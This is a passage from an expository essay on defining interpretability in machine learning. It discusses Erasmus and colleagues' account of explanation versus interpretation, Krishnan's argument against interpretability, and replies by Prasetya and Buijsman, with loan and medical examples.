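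The proposal also treats interventions and counterfactuals as forms of *Bayesian inversion*, which means reasoning backwards from evidence to what probably produced it. When a radiologist corrects a concept bottleneck model's estimate of a narrowed joint, the correction is new evidence that replaces the estimate. For a counterfactual, the user first infers the unobserved circumstances from what happened, then changes a concept and predicts the result. Karimi and colleagues followed the same steps to work out how a raise would affect an applicant's savings. In principle, one algorithm could handle all these queries.

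This describes different queries with the same mathematics, but it doesn't reduce the three notions to one. Interpretability still has four separate conditions. Barbiero and colleagues describe interactivity as a direct consequence of supporting these queries, but a lender could build a model that meets all four conditions and still not let applicants query it.

The definition also works only if someone knows which forms of model a user can reason about. It may be possible to know this about a student in a known course, but it would be much harder for everyone who applies for a loan. The position paper reports no experiments and calls on other researchers to check whether the properties people want from interpretable models follow from the symmetries.

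### Explanations that nobody can follow

*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) argues that neural networks are already explainable and that the difficulty is understanding the explanations. The paper bases this on four established accounts of scientific explanation. In one of them, the *deductive-nomological* account, explaining an event means deriving it from laws and facts. For example, we can explain why a steel ball moved using the law that magnets attract steel and the fact that someone brought a magnet close to the ball. Adding friction, distance and more detailed laws makes the derivation harder to follow, but it is still an explanation.

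They apply this to an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast density. To explain one result, someone could list the image's values and all the network's weights, then calculate the category from them. This is a genuine explanation by their standard, even if no doctor or patient could follow it.

They define *interpretation* as "something that one does to an explanation to make it more understandable". Interpretation produces a second explanation from the first. For example, LIME restricts the explanation to one case, such as one patient, and replaces the network with a simpler formula that approximates it. Replacing an obscure variable name with "radiologically white tissue" is also interpretation.

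The result is not always easier to understand. A decision tree can approximate a neural network as closely as one likes, but for useful networks the tree tends to be very large. Erasmus and colleagues also point out that people can understand one version of something but not another, such as a sentence in their own language but not its translation. For example, the lender's table and its counting rule give the same decisions, but only the rule is easy to understand.

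The philosopher Yunus Prasetya objected that Erasmus and Brunet had left out an influential account of explanation, which holds that science explains by deriving many facts from a few patterns of argument. A long description of one network unifies little, because it adds many premises and may explain only that network's outputs. Erasmus and Brunet (2022) replied in *Interpretability and Unification* that such an explanation may be unimpressive but is still an explanation. They added that methods such as approximating a network with a decision tree do unify the field, because researchers can apply them to many networks.

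Erasmus and colleagues' position is consistent, but it makes "explainable" a much less useful word. If every neural network is explainable, a lender could satisfy a demand for an explanation by sending the applicant a million weights. Erasmus and colleagues would say that people should demand interpretability instead, but this moves the dispute to what "interpretability" means. Others argue that whether something is an explanation depends on who wants it and why. According to *Explanation for Whom?* (2026), a developer and a regulator can study the same feature-attribution chart and disagree about whether it explains anything, because they have different questions.

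What-if questions don't fit neatly into this scheme either. An applicant who tries different figures on a lender's website can learn how the model responds without having an explanation to simplify, so they aren't interpreting anything in Erasmus and colleagues' sense.

### Whether interpretability is needed

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan questions whether people need interpretability at all. She argues that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a technical definition has captured it. If she is right, both the complexity measure and the four symmetries have this problem. But people seem to agree enough about interpretability to reject some definitions, such as one that ranks a million-row table as more interpretable than a short formula.

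Her second argument is that interpretability is usually a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and that there may be other ways to achieve it. For example, an auditor can look for discrimination by comparing a lender's decisions on thousands of files. Knowing the mechanism may not even help to justify a decision. She compares this to asking someone why they gave an answer and hearing how their neurons had fired. But she doesn't consider her case final. *Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021) summarizes her paper and quotes her as saying that it "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

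Erasmus and colleagues accept that some of these problems have other solutions, but see no reason to stop trying to define interpretability. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, answers two related arguments. One, from the philosopher Scott Robbins, is that anyone who can tell good reasons from bad ones could program the good reasons directly and wouldn't need machine learning. Buijsman replies that people can recognise a cat, or a good driver, without being able to write down the rules.

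Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Buijsman answers that those doctors could still explain why they prescribed it, for instance because it had helped similar patients. In his view, a decision-making model should be compared with the doctor rather than the drug.

Krishnan's second argument is strongest when people know what they want to test. A check for racial discrimination, for example, would not have revealed the pneumonia model's dangerous treatment of asthma. Sometimes people also need the reasons themselves. An applicant who wants to contest a loan refusal needs to know what the lender based it on, and tests of the model's overall accuracy or fairness don't provide that.
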